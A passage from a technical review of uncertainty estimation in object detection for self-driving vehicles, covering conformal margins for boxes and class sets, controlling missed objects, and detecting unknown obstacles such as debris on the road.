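The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated failure rate by the number of coordinates. For 90% box coverage, each of the four coordinates may fail 2.5% of the time and so needs 97.5% coverage. With 999 held-out objects, the margin for each coordinate is its 975th smallest error, because 1,000 × 0.975 = 975. The chance that at least one range fails is at most the sum of the four separate chances, 4 × 2.5% = 10%, however the errors are related.

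The correction makes the margins barely wider than necessary if the four errors are independent, since 0.975⁴ is 90.4%. If all four ranges always failed together, the true coverage would be 97.5% and the margins would be wider than necessary. Real boxes fall between these two cases, because a distant or half-hidden car is hard to locate on every side.

Timans and colleagues reduce this waste with a method called max-rank, which replaces each error with its rank among all errors for that coordinate, keeps the worst of the four ranks for each object, and takes the quantile of those. They report substantially narrower ranges than with Bonferroni. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Mukama, 2024) gets smaller regions by modelling how the four errors depend on each other.

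A weaker guarantee also allows smaller margins. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a study of railway signals, also considers a guarantee that boxes cover at least 90% of the target's pixels on average, instead of the entire target 90% of the time. Taylor and colleagues report that the weaker guarantee stretched one detector's boxes by a factor of 1.56, compared with 9.83 for a stricter one. A vehicle passing close to a cyclist probably needs the stricter guarantee, since the uncovered pixels might include part of the cyclist, such as an elbow.

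### Margins that grow with the stated uncertainty

A fixed margin of 14 pixels is very large for a distant car 20 pixels wide, but may be too small for a truck that fills half the image. When Timans and colleagues used fixed margins on BDD100K, overall coverage reached the 90% target, but coverage fell well short of it for objects that appear large in the image, which are often the closest vehicles.

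Scaled margins use the detector's own uncertainty estimate *σ̂* for each edge. Engineers divide every held-out error by *σ̂*, take the quantile *q̂* of the results, and multiply it by the *σ̂* of the new edge:

$$\text{score}=\frac{|\text{predicted edge}-\text{true edge}|}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \text{margin}=\hat q\,\hat\sigma$$

If *q̂* is 2.5, an edge with an estimated standard deviation *σ̂* of 2 pixels gets a margin of 5 pixels, and one with a *σ̂* of 10 pixels gets a margin of 25. The estimates don't have to be calibrated. If they are all ten times too small, *q̂* comes out ten times larger and the margins stay the same. But scaling the margins by *σ̂* only helps if *σ̂* is higher for objects that are harder to locate.

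Timans and colleagues took *σ̂* from the disagreement among five detectors. This made coverage more even across object sizes, though the ranges were slightly wider on average.

The same paper reports that, without conformal correction, a deep ensemble's ranges on COCO were 12 pixels wide on average and contained all four true coordinates for only 21% of objects. Gaussian YOLOv3's ranges were 7 pixels wide and contained all four for 8%. Fixed conformal margins on a Faster R-CNN gave ranges that were 55 pixels wide and contained all four for 88%, close to the 90% target.

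### Sets of possible classes

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The error of a held-out object is then one minus the probability the detector gave its true class. If the chosen quantile of these errors is 0.95, the set for a new object includes every class with a probability of at least 0.05. An object with 0.6 for "truck", 0.3 for "bus", 0.06 for "car" and less than 0.05 for every other class gets the set {truck, bus, car}.

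Timans and colleagues use these sets to choose the box margin. They calculate a separate margin for each class, because the typical error on a bus differs from that on a pedestrian. But if the detector mistakes a bus for a car, the box gets the car's margin, which may be too small. So they first form a set that contains the true class 99% of the time, then apply the largest margin of any class in the set. If the margins are 10 pixels for cars, 18 for trucks and 25 for buses, an object that might be a car or a truck gets 18.

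If the two steps succeed independently, both succeed at least 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% of the time. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) argue that the steps are not independent, because occlusion and distance make an object harder both to classify and to locate. They show that the bound still holds if success in one step makes success in the other more likely. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, because adding the two failure rates, as in the Bonferroni correction, gives a bound of 89% without assuming independence.

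The two-step method reached its targets for both classes and boxes on COCO, Cityscapes and BDD100K. Its predicted sets contained up to about four classes on average.

### Fixed and scaled margins on three driving datasets

Ries and colleagues tested whether variance outputs could replace the slower ensemble as a source of *σ̂*. They trained one detector on KITTI and another on BDD100K. They also ran the second detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, using the eight classes that CODA and BDD100K share. In the table, IoU compares the true box with the widened one, so needlessly wide margins lower it.

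| | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled | Change in interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% | −18% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% | −8% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% | −11% |

The interval score adds the width of each range to a penalty for missing the true edge, so lower is better. Here, each pixel by which a range misses the edge adds as much to the score as 20 pixels of extra width. The scaled margins improved the score on all three datasets, which means that besides being narrower, they balanced width and coverage better.

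The coverage figures look low because Ries and colleagues allowed each of the four coordinates to fail 10% of the time. By the Bonferroni argument, that guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. All the results exceed this, but between a quarter and a third of detected objects fell outside their margins on at least one side. A vehicle would need a much lower failure rate per coordinate.

With scaling, measured coverage fell by a statistically significant two to three points, so Ries and colleagues' claim that scaling does not sacrifice coverage is true only of the guarantee. The likely reason for the drop is that fixed margins fail mostly on difficult objects, where several edges are wrong at once. Each edge is still covered about 90% of the time with scaling, but difficult objects get more room and easy ones less, which spreads the failures over more boxes.

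The paper's reported gains of up to 19% in IoU and 39% in interval score match its two-step test on KITTI with a 5% failure rate per coordinate. In that test, IoU rose from 59.0% to 70.2%, and coverage was 88% with either kind of margin. Fixed margins perform especially badly in the two-step method because one uncertain class can widen every side of an easy box. Ries and colleagues ran this test only on KITTI, where the detector classified over 99% of objects correctly and the sets averaged 1.8 classes. They expected larger sets and excessive margins on the other two datasets.

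On CODA, the best scaled margins raised IoU by 14% and lowered the interval score by 13%. Compared with BDD100K, coverage was about two points lower, and the margins corrected fewer of the detector's badly placed boxes.

Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test under dataset shift and as an illustration of what happens when exchangeability fails. But all their experiments split the data at random, with 80% for calibration and 20% for testing, so the margins for CODA must have been fitted on other CODA objects, even though the dataset was unfamiliar to the detector. A harder test would be to fit the margins on BDD100K and apply them to CODA, as a company would have to do if its vehicles met scenes it had not collected. We can infer little about the result of that test from the small loss of coverage on CODA.

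### What an average over detected objects leaves out

Suppose 95% of the objects are cars and 5% are cyclists. Margins that cover 94% of the cars and 14% of the cyclists have an overall coverage of 90%, so they meet a 90% guarantee. If the vehicle enters a district where half the objects are cyclists, coverage drops to 54%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that changing the mix of classes in a test set was enough to break the guarantee. A guarantee for each individual object would be better, but mathematicians have proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

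The guarantee also covers only objects that the detector found. If the detector finds 70% of the objects and the margins cover 90% of those, only 63% of all objects have a valid bound. With railway signals, margins raised the share of detected signals that lay entirely inside their boxes from 10.6% to 92.1%. But *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) warns that margins cannot replace a good detector, because a guarantee on a few boxes is of little use if the detector misses many signals.

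Timans and colleagues count an object as found only if a predicted box matches it with an IoU of at least 0.5. A box of the right size that is more than a third of its width too far to one side falls below that threshold, so they leave its error out when they calculate the margins. The planner has no access to the true boxes, so it can't determine whether a given box would have matched.

The argument fails at its first step for a mattress. If the detector draws a box around it and labels it "truck", the margin comes from errors on ordinary road users. The mattress is not another draw from that group, so its error is not equally likely to have every rank, and could exceed all 999 recorded errors every time. The set of classes can't contain the right answer either, because "mattress" is not on the list. A set may be empty when no class is probable enough, which could indicate an unfamiliar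 object. But Timans and colleagues fill empty sets with the most probable class, and Ries and colleagues also rule them out, because the set determines which box margin is used.

### Separate margins and weights

Calculating a separate margin for each class fixes the problem with the cyclists, since each class then has its own 90% guarantee. As with class-by-class recalibration, engineers need enough labelled examples of each class. With a tolerated failure rate of 2.5% per coordinate, the minimum is 39 examples, and the margin is then the largest error among them. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class for stable margins, but their own datasets had fewer for some classes.

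The same approach works for groups of images, such as those taken in fog or at night. It requires labelled examples from each condition, and the vehicle must detect which condition it is in.

When conditions change, engineers can give more weight to held-out objects that resemble the new ones. If they know that half the road users in a district are cyclists, they can weight the held-out cyclists to count for half. This assumes that only the mix of road users has changed and that cyclists in the district look much like the held-out ones.

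For less simple changes, nobody knows the right weights. Taylor and colleagues point out that the guarantee then loosens by an amount that depends on the distance between the old and new distributions, which is unknown in practice. Weighting can still help. In an experiment they cite, on artificial data with sudden changes, it reduced the error rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just under the 20% limit. But weighting only changes how much each object in the calibration data counts, so it can't help with a mattress if none of those objects resembles one.

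Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled images from the new conditions and let the classifier label them provisionally. Their guarantee assumes a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed. In tests on small pictures of digits and everyday objects, the method recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The tests did not include driving scenes.

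### Limiting the share of missed objects

Conformal risk control extends the method from errors in a box to other kinds of loss, including missed objects. Engineers run the detector on *n* labelled images and calculate the average share of objects missed, *R̂*(*τ*), at each score threshold *τ*. They then choose the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

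The second term allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 999 images and a limit of 20%, the average share missed in those images may be at most 19.9%. If the new image is exchangeable with the others, the expected share missed in it is no more than 20%.

This is an average over images, not objects. If a detector misses the only pedestrian in one image and finds all 19 cars in another, it has missed 5% of the objects, but the average share missed per image is 50%.

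Andéol and colleagues combine all three kinds of control. They first set the score threshold, then the box margins and the class sets. With a limit of 2% for the first step, DETR kept about 19 boxes per image on COCO, where an image contains about seven objects. But the loss in this step measures only whether there are enough boxes, not whether they are on the objects. The method also puts no limit on false alarms.

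A method that controls the share of missed objects can produce few false alarms or many, depending on the data. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) controls the share of missed nodules in lung scans. Taylor and colleagues report about two false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three doctors had marked, but 118 when the set included nodules on which few doctors agreed.

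Taylor and colleagues applied the method to driving, using a YOLOv8 model that they did not retrain. They counted an object as found only if a box of the right class overlapped it enough, and allowed at most 20% of objects to be missed. On BDD100K, with a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Choosing a threshold for each night-time condition brought the share missed back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a vehicle to brake for. On DAWN, a smaller dataset of bad weather, separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share missed between 18.8% and 19.4%, with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog.

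Separate thresholds for different weather work only if the vehicle can recognize the weather, and the camera-based methods that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably recognize fog. Between 11% and 18% of the objects also had no matching box even at the lowest score they considered, so no threshold could guarantee a miss rate of 5% with this detector.

Those figures count only labelled objects, so an unlabelled mattress in a calibration image does not add to the share missed, even if the detector draws no box around it. Engineers could extend the guarantee to debris by labelling it in the calibration images and counting a box of any class as a detection. The guarantee would then hold for debris that is as common and as hard to detect as the debris in those images.

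## Does high uncertainty reveal an object of an unknown kind?

Conformal guarantees cover only the kinds of object that engineers have labelled. Supporters of probabilistic detection also hope that a detector will report high uncertainty for an object of an unknown kind.

A detector's uncertainty can fail to reveal an object of an unknown kind, such as a mattress in the lane. The detector may confidently label the mattress "truck", or it may report no box and therefore no uncertainty.

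### Deleting the uncertain boxes

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, tested the idea with an SSD trained on COCO. They ran it on 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of which have no class in COCO. They expected boxes on unknown objects to have high class entropy, especially after averaging over repeated passes with dropout, so they deleted every box whose entropy exceeded a threshold. Their absolute open-set error is the number of remaining boxes that label an unknown object as a known class. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

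| | F1 score | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| Ordinary SSD, entropy threshold | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, same F1 as ordinary SSD | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, best F1 | 0.270 | 20,991 |
| Dropout, 42 passes, best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

At the same F1 score, dropout reduced the open-set errors by more than half. An entropy threshold on the ordinary detector removed almost a third of them without any sampling. With a looser threshold, dropout found many more known objects but also mislabelled more unknown ones than the ordinary detector did. These are counts of boxes, and one object can have several.

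Miller and colleagues also tested 75 images from a robot on their campus. In one, the ordinary SSD labelled a drinks shelf "refrigerator" four times. The entropy threshold left two of these errors and deleted both correct detections of a person. With dropout, all four errors disappeared and one correct detection remained. The later comparisons in which dropout did no better than a plain class score used familiar classes, so they don't contradict this result.

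A detector that never draws a box around an unknown object has an open-set error of zero. That may suit a robot looking for chairs in an office, but a vehicle has to detect a mattress on the road. If its software deletes the uncertain box, it removes the warning along with the wrong label. Marking the box "unknown" would keep the warning, but the open-set error would be the same as if the box were deleted.

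### Why an elephant becomes a cow

Detectors can give unknown objects wrong labels with high confidence. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, trained detectors on 20 classes that include cows and horses but not elephants. In their opening examples, which feature elephants, a Faster R-CNN reports a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and a RetinaNet reports a cow with 0.77. A score threshold strict enough to remove such boxes would probably also remove many correct detections of cows.

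Dhamija and colleagues trace the problem to how detectors reject what they are not looking for:

- Faster R-CNN and SSD have a background class, but no training set can include examples of everything that belongs in it. In practice the software also doesn't compare the background probability with the others, because it exceeds that of the right class even for known objects.
- RetinaNet scores each class separately, and the region of feature space that counts as "cow" has no outer limit, so an object unlike any cow in the training data can still land deep inside it.
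- YOLO detectors of that period first estimate whether a region contains any known object. This "objectness" score also turned out to be high for many unknown objects.

They also distinguish unknown objects that appear in the training images from those that don't. Detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects in their training images as background. Training doesn't directly constrain the output for kinds of object that never appear in those images, so the detector may ignore them or label them as a known class.

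### Box uncertainty on unknown images

The box distributions might indicate an unknown object when the predicted class does not. Harakeh and Waslander ran their COCO-trained detectors on COCO images, photographs from another collection (OpenImages) with the same classes, and OpenImages photographs with none of those classes. The box distributions of false alarms were most spread out on the images without known classes and least spread out on COCO. This held for all three training losses, and they conclude that variance outputs can reliably capture dataset shift.

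This is encouraging, because nobody had trained the variances to respond to unknown objects. But it compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't show how often a threshold would catch an individual box. It also compares false alarms with other false alarms, whereas a planner needs to tell a box on a mattress from a correct box on a car. Larger boxes tend to have larger errors in pixels, so box size may explain some of the difference.

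### Scoring a finished box

Most later methods let the detector draw its boxes as usual, then calculate a score for each box that should differ between known and unknown objects. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), which proposes a 3D detector for unknown objects on the road, describes this two-step design as the prevalent approach.

The simplest score is the maximum class probability. An object whose highest class probability is 0.4 is more likely to be unknown than one whose highest is 0.95. This score fails for the elephant with a "cow" probability of 0.96.

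The energy score uses the network's raw outputs, or logits, before it converts them into probabilities. With *f*ₖ as the logit for class *k* of *K* classes, the energy is

$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k}$$

Suppose a detector with seven classes gives one box a logit of 8 for "truck" and 4 for each other class, and another box 3 for "truck" and −1 for each other class. Both boxes get a probability of 0.90 for "truck", because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. But their energies are −8.1 and −3.1. The second box has a lower logit for every class, which might indicate an unknown object.

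A weakness of the energy score is that ordinary training does not require known objects to have low energy, even if they often do. Adding a constant to all the logits of a box changes its energy but not its probabilities, so the usual classification loss stays the same.

Distance scores use the same idea as feature-density methods, with *z* as the box's feature vector from a layer before the output. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with its own mean *μ*ₖ and a shared covariance *Σ*:

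$$D(z)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Another version measures the distance to the nearest training examples, without assuming any particular shape.

### Training on invented outliers

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, train the detector to give unknown objects a different energy. They had no examples of unknown objects, so they invented some as feature vectors, which is much easier than generating whole images. VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, works as follows:

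1. During training, store the feature vectors of 1,000 recent objects from each class.
2. Calculate the mean of each class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep the least likely one. This virtual outlier lies at the edge of the class.
4. Pass the outliers and the real objects through the last layer and calculate their energies. The energy formula now has a learned weight for each class, because some classes are much more common than others.
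5. Train a small network *φ* to turn each energy into a probability that the object is known, 1/(1 + e^φ(E)). Add its loss to the usual losses for classes and boxes, so the detector's features adapt too.
6. In use, calculate this probability for every box and mark the box "unknown" if it falls below a threshold.

Du and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, this time with ten classes, and took their unknown objects from COCO and OpenImages images that were meant to contain none of these classes. They treated every box in those images as unknown and reported two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random box from the known data looks more "known" than a random box from the unknown images. Guessing gives 50%. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% recall) is the share of boxes from the unknown images that pass as known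 when the threshold is set so that 95% of the boxes from the known data pass.

| Score | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 75.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Energy | 77.5% | 79.6% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.9% | 86.9% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| VOS | 86.9% | 88.5% | 44.3% | 35.5% |

VOS barely changed mAP (31.3%, compared with 31.2% for the ordinary detector), but 35% to 44% of the boxes in the unknown images were still accepted as road users or traffic signs.

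Three kinds of outliers gave similar results in a test with a detector trained on everyday photographs. The AUROC was 88.7% with VOS's outliers, 86.0% with random noise in their place, and 90.2% with real photographs of other objects. Image regions that the detector had classified as background worked much worse, with an AUROC of 63% to 77%.

### The objects that never counted

Both measures start from boxes, so an unknown object without a box has no effect on them. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happened in the benchmark that Du and colleagues introduced and later papers adopted. The Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no box above its score threshold in 59% of the OpenImages images and 45% of the COCO images. With VOS, the figures were 54% and 40%. The published scores for these two image sets therefore came from only about half of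 their images.

The benchmark's unknown images also contained known objects. Du and colleagues had checked the images by hand to exclude such objects, but Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. Both are classes in PASCAL VOC, the collection of everyday photographs that served as the benchmark's other training set. If a detector correctly found a person in one of these images, the benchmark counted the box as unknown.

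Even a correctly flagged box may not lie on the unknown object. In one image, the detector missed several camels and reported a car that wasn't there. Marking the false car as unknown would improve the AUROC, even though the camels would remain undetected.

Montoya and colleagues removed the images with known classes, added new ones and compared the boxes with the labelled unknown objects. They used two further measures:

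- Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that get a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and the mark "unknown".
- Normalized open-set error is the share that get such a box but keep a known class.

Suppose there are 100 unknown objects, and the detector marks 5 as unknown, labels 15 "truck" and misses the other 80, which have no matching box. Unknown recall is 5% and the open-set error is 15%. The AUROC could still be 100% if a different threshold would separate all 20 boxes on unknown objects from those on known objects.

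### Near, far and farther objects

The new benchmark has 7,767 images. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, it separates "near" unknown objects, which resemble a known class (as a zebra resembles a horse, or a fox a dog), from "far" ones. For detectors trained on BDD100K, Montoya and colleagues call the unknown objects "farther", because the images have even less in common with the training data.

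They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, with up to about a dozen scores each. The table shows results for the unknown objects from COCO, using one of the better scores for each detector (energy for Faster R-CNN and feature distances for the others). The last column is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Detector | Unknown objects | Marked unknown | Given a known class | No matching box |
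|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | near | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59% |
| | far | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80% |
| | farther | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95% |
| YOLOv8 | near | 18.8% | 24.9% | 56% |
| | far | 12.7% | 11.4% | 76% |
| | farther | 4.8% | 0.1% | 95% |
| RT-DETR | near | 22.8% | 0.9% | 76% |
| | far | 6.6% | 0.7% | 93% |
| | farther | 25.0% | 0.2% | 75% |

In every row, more than half of the unknown objects had no matching box. Near objects were easier to find than far ones, whereas in image classification the most similar classes are usually the hardest to recognize as unknown. A likely reason is that a zebra looks enough like a horse to get a box, while a detector has learned to ignore objects that resemble none of its classes. Near objects were also more likely to be assigned a known class.

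By this logic, the detector would probably draw a box around a motorised tricycle but give it the wrong label. It is more likely to miss a mattress lying flat, because the mattress looks little like any road user.

RT-DETR is an exception to the pattern on the farther objects from OpenImages, where its unknown recall was 14.9%. This result is hard to interpret because Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on COCO's 80 classes, so its earlier training had covered many of these "unknown" objects.

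### A better score for the same few boxes

For the farther objects from COCO, too, the older measures are a poor guide to how well a detector finds unknown objects. All the detectors in the next table were trained on BDD100K.

| Detector and score | AUROC | FPR95 | Unknown recall | Open-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, maximum class probability | 80.0% | 77.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, energy | 72.4% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
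| Faster R-CNN, distance in an earlier layer | 96.6% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS, energy | 84.8% | 49.1% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| RT-DETR, maximum class probability | 79.4% | 60.9% | 11.8% | 15.4% |
| RT-DETR, energy | 57.9% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | 99.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.2% |

For the ordinary Faster R-CNN, unknown recall and open-set error add up to about 5% whichever score is used, because the detector drew matching boxes around only about one unknown object in twenty. The distance score sorts the detector's boxes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 96.6%, but no score can recover the unknown objects that have no matching box.

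VOS raised the AUROC of the energy score by 12 points but raised recall of unknown objects by less than two. Its AUROC on these images was only about two points lower than Du and colleagues originally reported. The known objects in the old benchmark therefore did little to inflate this result, and the missing boxes are the more serious flaw.

No score was best for all detectors. The energy score found some unknown objects with Faster R-CNN but none with RT-DETR. An engineer who changes the detector would have to test the scores again.

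The high figures for distance scores may also be partly due to the test's design. The known boxes come from driving footage and the unknown ones from everyday photographs, so the scores could partly reflect a difference in picture style. That difference would be absent on the road, where a mattress would appear in the same kind of footage as the cars around it. With Faster R-CNN, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 60% for near objects, where both sets are everyday photographs, and 90% for farther ones. But with RT-DETR it reached 97% for near objects from COCO, so style can't be the whole explanation.

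AUROC and FPR95 are still useful because they correlated moderately with unknown recall across all the tests and don't require anyone to have labelled every unknown object. Unknown recall also depends on the detector's score threshold, which Montoya and colleagues set to give the best mAP on known objects. They suggest lowering it to keep more candidates for the scores to sort. That might recover some ignored objects, but with more false alarms.

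### Painting obstacles into street scenes

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained a detector to draw boxes around unexpected objects it would otherwise miss. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to add 90 kinds of them to driving images, either in place of a labelled object or on empty road. The detector learned them all as one additional class, like the "other" class an engineer might add for debris, but with generated objects instead of photographed ones.

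The generator sometimes painted a new car instead of a penguin, or painted nothing. A second detector, which finds objects from a text description, checked every edit. If it found a car, the researchers restored the original image and label, and if it found nothing, they removed the box. This left 15,604 painted objects in 10,702 images. Without the restoring step, the detector being trained would have learned that some cars are unknown objects. Restoring the originals raised its average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

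Ilyas and colleagues tested the detector on photographs of real obstacles and compared it with VOS and with a detector trained only on the known classes. They counted every box from this last detector as a possible unknown object, whatever its label. All three were trained on the same driving dataset.

| Test set | Measure | Known classes only | VOS | Painted obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Recall | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
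| | False boxes | 144 | 17 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | Recall | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% |
| | False boxes | 6,772 | 2,359 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | Recall | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% |
| | False boxes | 3,932 | 921 | 2,565 |

VOS detected only 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle. Its virtual outliers enter the network after the detector has proposed its boxes, so they affect how it classifies a box but do little to make it propose one around an obstacle. Obstacles painted into the training images train both the proposal and the classification steps. This may also explain why an extra class worked for Ilyas and colleagues, while Du and colleagues got worse results when they gave their virtual outliers a separate class.

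The three columns may also reflect differences in detector design. Comparing the same detector with and without painted obstacles avoids this problem. With the painted obstacles, average precision on the unknown objects rose from 12.0% to 48.7% on RoadObstacle, from 2.4% to 26.0% on RoadAnomaly and from 5.2% to 32.2% on LostAndFound. A quarter of the painted obstacles was enough for most of this gain.

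The detectors had evidently learned something about strange objects on roads in general, rather than only memorizing the 90 kinds of object in the training data. Twenty of those kinds also appear in the test images. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 from the training data, the first detector's average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. Removing 20 kinds that were not in the test images lowered it by up to half a point. A second detector, which also uses text, lost more on LostAndFound, but the loss was about the same whichever 20 kinds were removed (3.6 and 4.1 points).

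Adding the extra class made the detector slightly worse on the known classes, reducing their mAP from 40.8% to 38.8%. Cars lost 1.2 points, while motorcycles lost 2.4 and bicycles 3.5. Motorcycles and bicycles are rarer in the data, and the painted obstacles had sometimes replaced them. A company would have to weigh the benefit of detecting more obstacles against the risk that the detector might miss more cyclists. Not painting over the rare classes could help, since buses, which the researchers never painted over, lost only 0.7 points.

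Success also depends on how closely the painted scenes match the real ones. RoadObstacle shows isolated objects on the road ahead, much like the painted images. RoadAnomaly consists of web pictures with different viewpoints and dense groups of objects, such as flocks of sheep, whereas each training image contained at most three painted obstacles. The detector missed 312 of the 731 objects in RoadAnomaly, so a vehicle would still have neither a box nor an uncertainty estimate for them.

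## What can find objects that the detector has no class for?

Even a detector trained with painted obstacles draws no box around many unexpected objects. Other methods avoid this problem because they don't start from a list of classes. They check whether anything stands on the road, or score each part of the image by how unfamiliar it is.

### Occupancy grids and other measurements of shape

An occupancy grid divides the ground around the vehicle into cells, perhaps 20 cm wide, and stores the probability that something occupies each one. A lidar pulse that returns from a cell raises its probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. The usual update adds log-odds:

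$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of occupancy given the latest measurement alone, and *ℓ*ₜ is the log-odds given all measurements so far. If a cell starts at 0.5 and three pulses each give *p*ₜ = 0.7, the odds become (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. A mattress raises the probability just as a car does. Empty cells end up near 0, while cells that no pulse has reached stay at 0.5, a difference that a list of boxes can't represent.

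The update can be overconfident because it treats measurements as independent. If the software misjudges the slope of the road, the same error affects every pulse, and the update soon rates a cell of bare asphalt as almost certainly occupied.

Camera-based occupancy grids use a neural network to predict from images whether each cell is occupied. Engineers often train the network against lidar measurements, so nobody has to label objects such as mattresses, but it can still fail on objects unlike those in its training data.

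Two cameras can also measure shape directly. *Lost and Found* (2016) used a pair mounted 21 cm apart. Its software fits two planes to each patch of the image, one sloped like a road and one upright, then compares how well each explains the difference between the two views. The ratio of the two likelihoods measures the strength of the evidence for an obstacle.

Low objects are hard to detect this way. Suppose these cameras are 1.2 metres above the ground and a mattress 20 cm thick lies 50 metres ahead. Its top edge shifts by 9.7 pixels between the two images, while bare road at the same place in the image would shift by 8.1. For a board 5 cm thick, the difference is only 0.4 pixels.

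In 2016, the best version covered about 40% of an obstacle's area on average, with about three false detections per image. It missed a low piece of timber. The evaluation excluded objects below 5 cm as harmless.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, used lidar to search a million driving scenes for unusual objects:

1. Remove all points at ground level.
2. Group the remaining points into clusters, using the angles between neighbouring points to tell where one object ends and the next begins.
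3. Draw a box around each cluster in the camera image, and delete boxes that mostly cover background such as buildings or trees.
4. Delete boxes that match an object found by an ordinary detector.

About 100,000 scenes remained, and people found a valid unusual object in 1,057 of them, so about 99% of the flagged scenes were false alarms. Stricter thresholds would have reduced false alarms but missed more real cases. The first step also removed tin cans and small branches, which Li and colleagues wanted to ignore.

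### Proposals without classes

Faster R-CNN learns its region proposals only from labelled classes. ORE, an "open-world" detector from 2021, takes high-scoring proposals that overlap no labelled object and trains on them as "unknown". An unlabelled mattress in a training image can then count as an object instead of background, but only if the network already gives it a high score. The output score measures how object-like a region is, and the training does not calibrate it as a probability.

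Li and colleagues tested methods for finding objects outside a detector's classes on their CODA dataset. Standard detectors trained on driving data reached an average recall of at most 12.8%. ORE did somewhat better, but ORE, plain region proposals and two anomaly detectors all failed to find the new kinds of object consistently.

Newer models are much better at outlining things. SAM3, a segmentation model from Meta, outlines whatever lies at a given point, so a grid of points produces outlines across the whole image. But an outline can also surround a shadow or a drawing on the road. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) notes that even a system that separated foreground from background perfectly would not understand the objects it had separated.

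### Scoring every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to each pixel, and anomaly segmentation adds a score for how unlikely the pixel is to belong to any known class. An object can therefore get a score even if no box is drawn around it, which avoids the main failure that *FindMeIfYouCan* exposed.

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, estimate feature density. Two large networks, pretrained without class labels, turn each patch of the image into a feature vector *z*. Normalizing flows, which are networks that compute exact probability densities, learn how these vectors are distributed for each of 19 street-scene classes *y*. The density of a new vector is

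$$p(z)=\sum_y p(z\mid y)\,P(y)$$

where *P*(*y*) is how common the class is. A low density means an unfamiliar patch. SAFe then averages the scores within each SAM3 outline, so that an object gets a consistent score, and sets the score to its minimum wherever SAM3 recognizes road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky.

These last two steps raised average precision on one set of small obstacles from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised the false positive rate from 2.5% to 11.0%. The false positive rate may have risen because an obstacle that SAM3 mistakes for road gets the lowest score.

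In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) train a small classifier to distinguish ordinary street scenes from objects cut out of everyday photographs and pasted into them. The classifier outputs separate amounts of evidence for "known" and "unknown", so a bicycle, which is rare in the training data, should produce little evidence for either instead of a confident "unknown".

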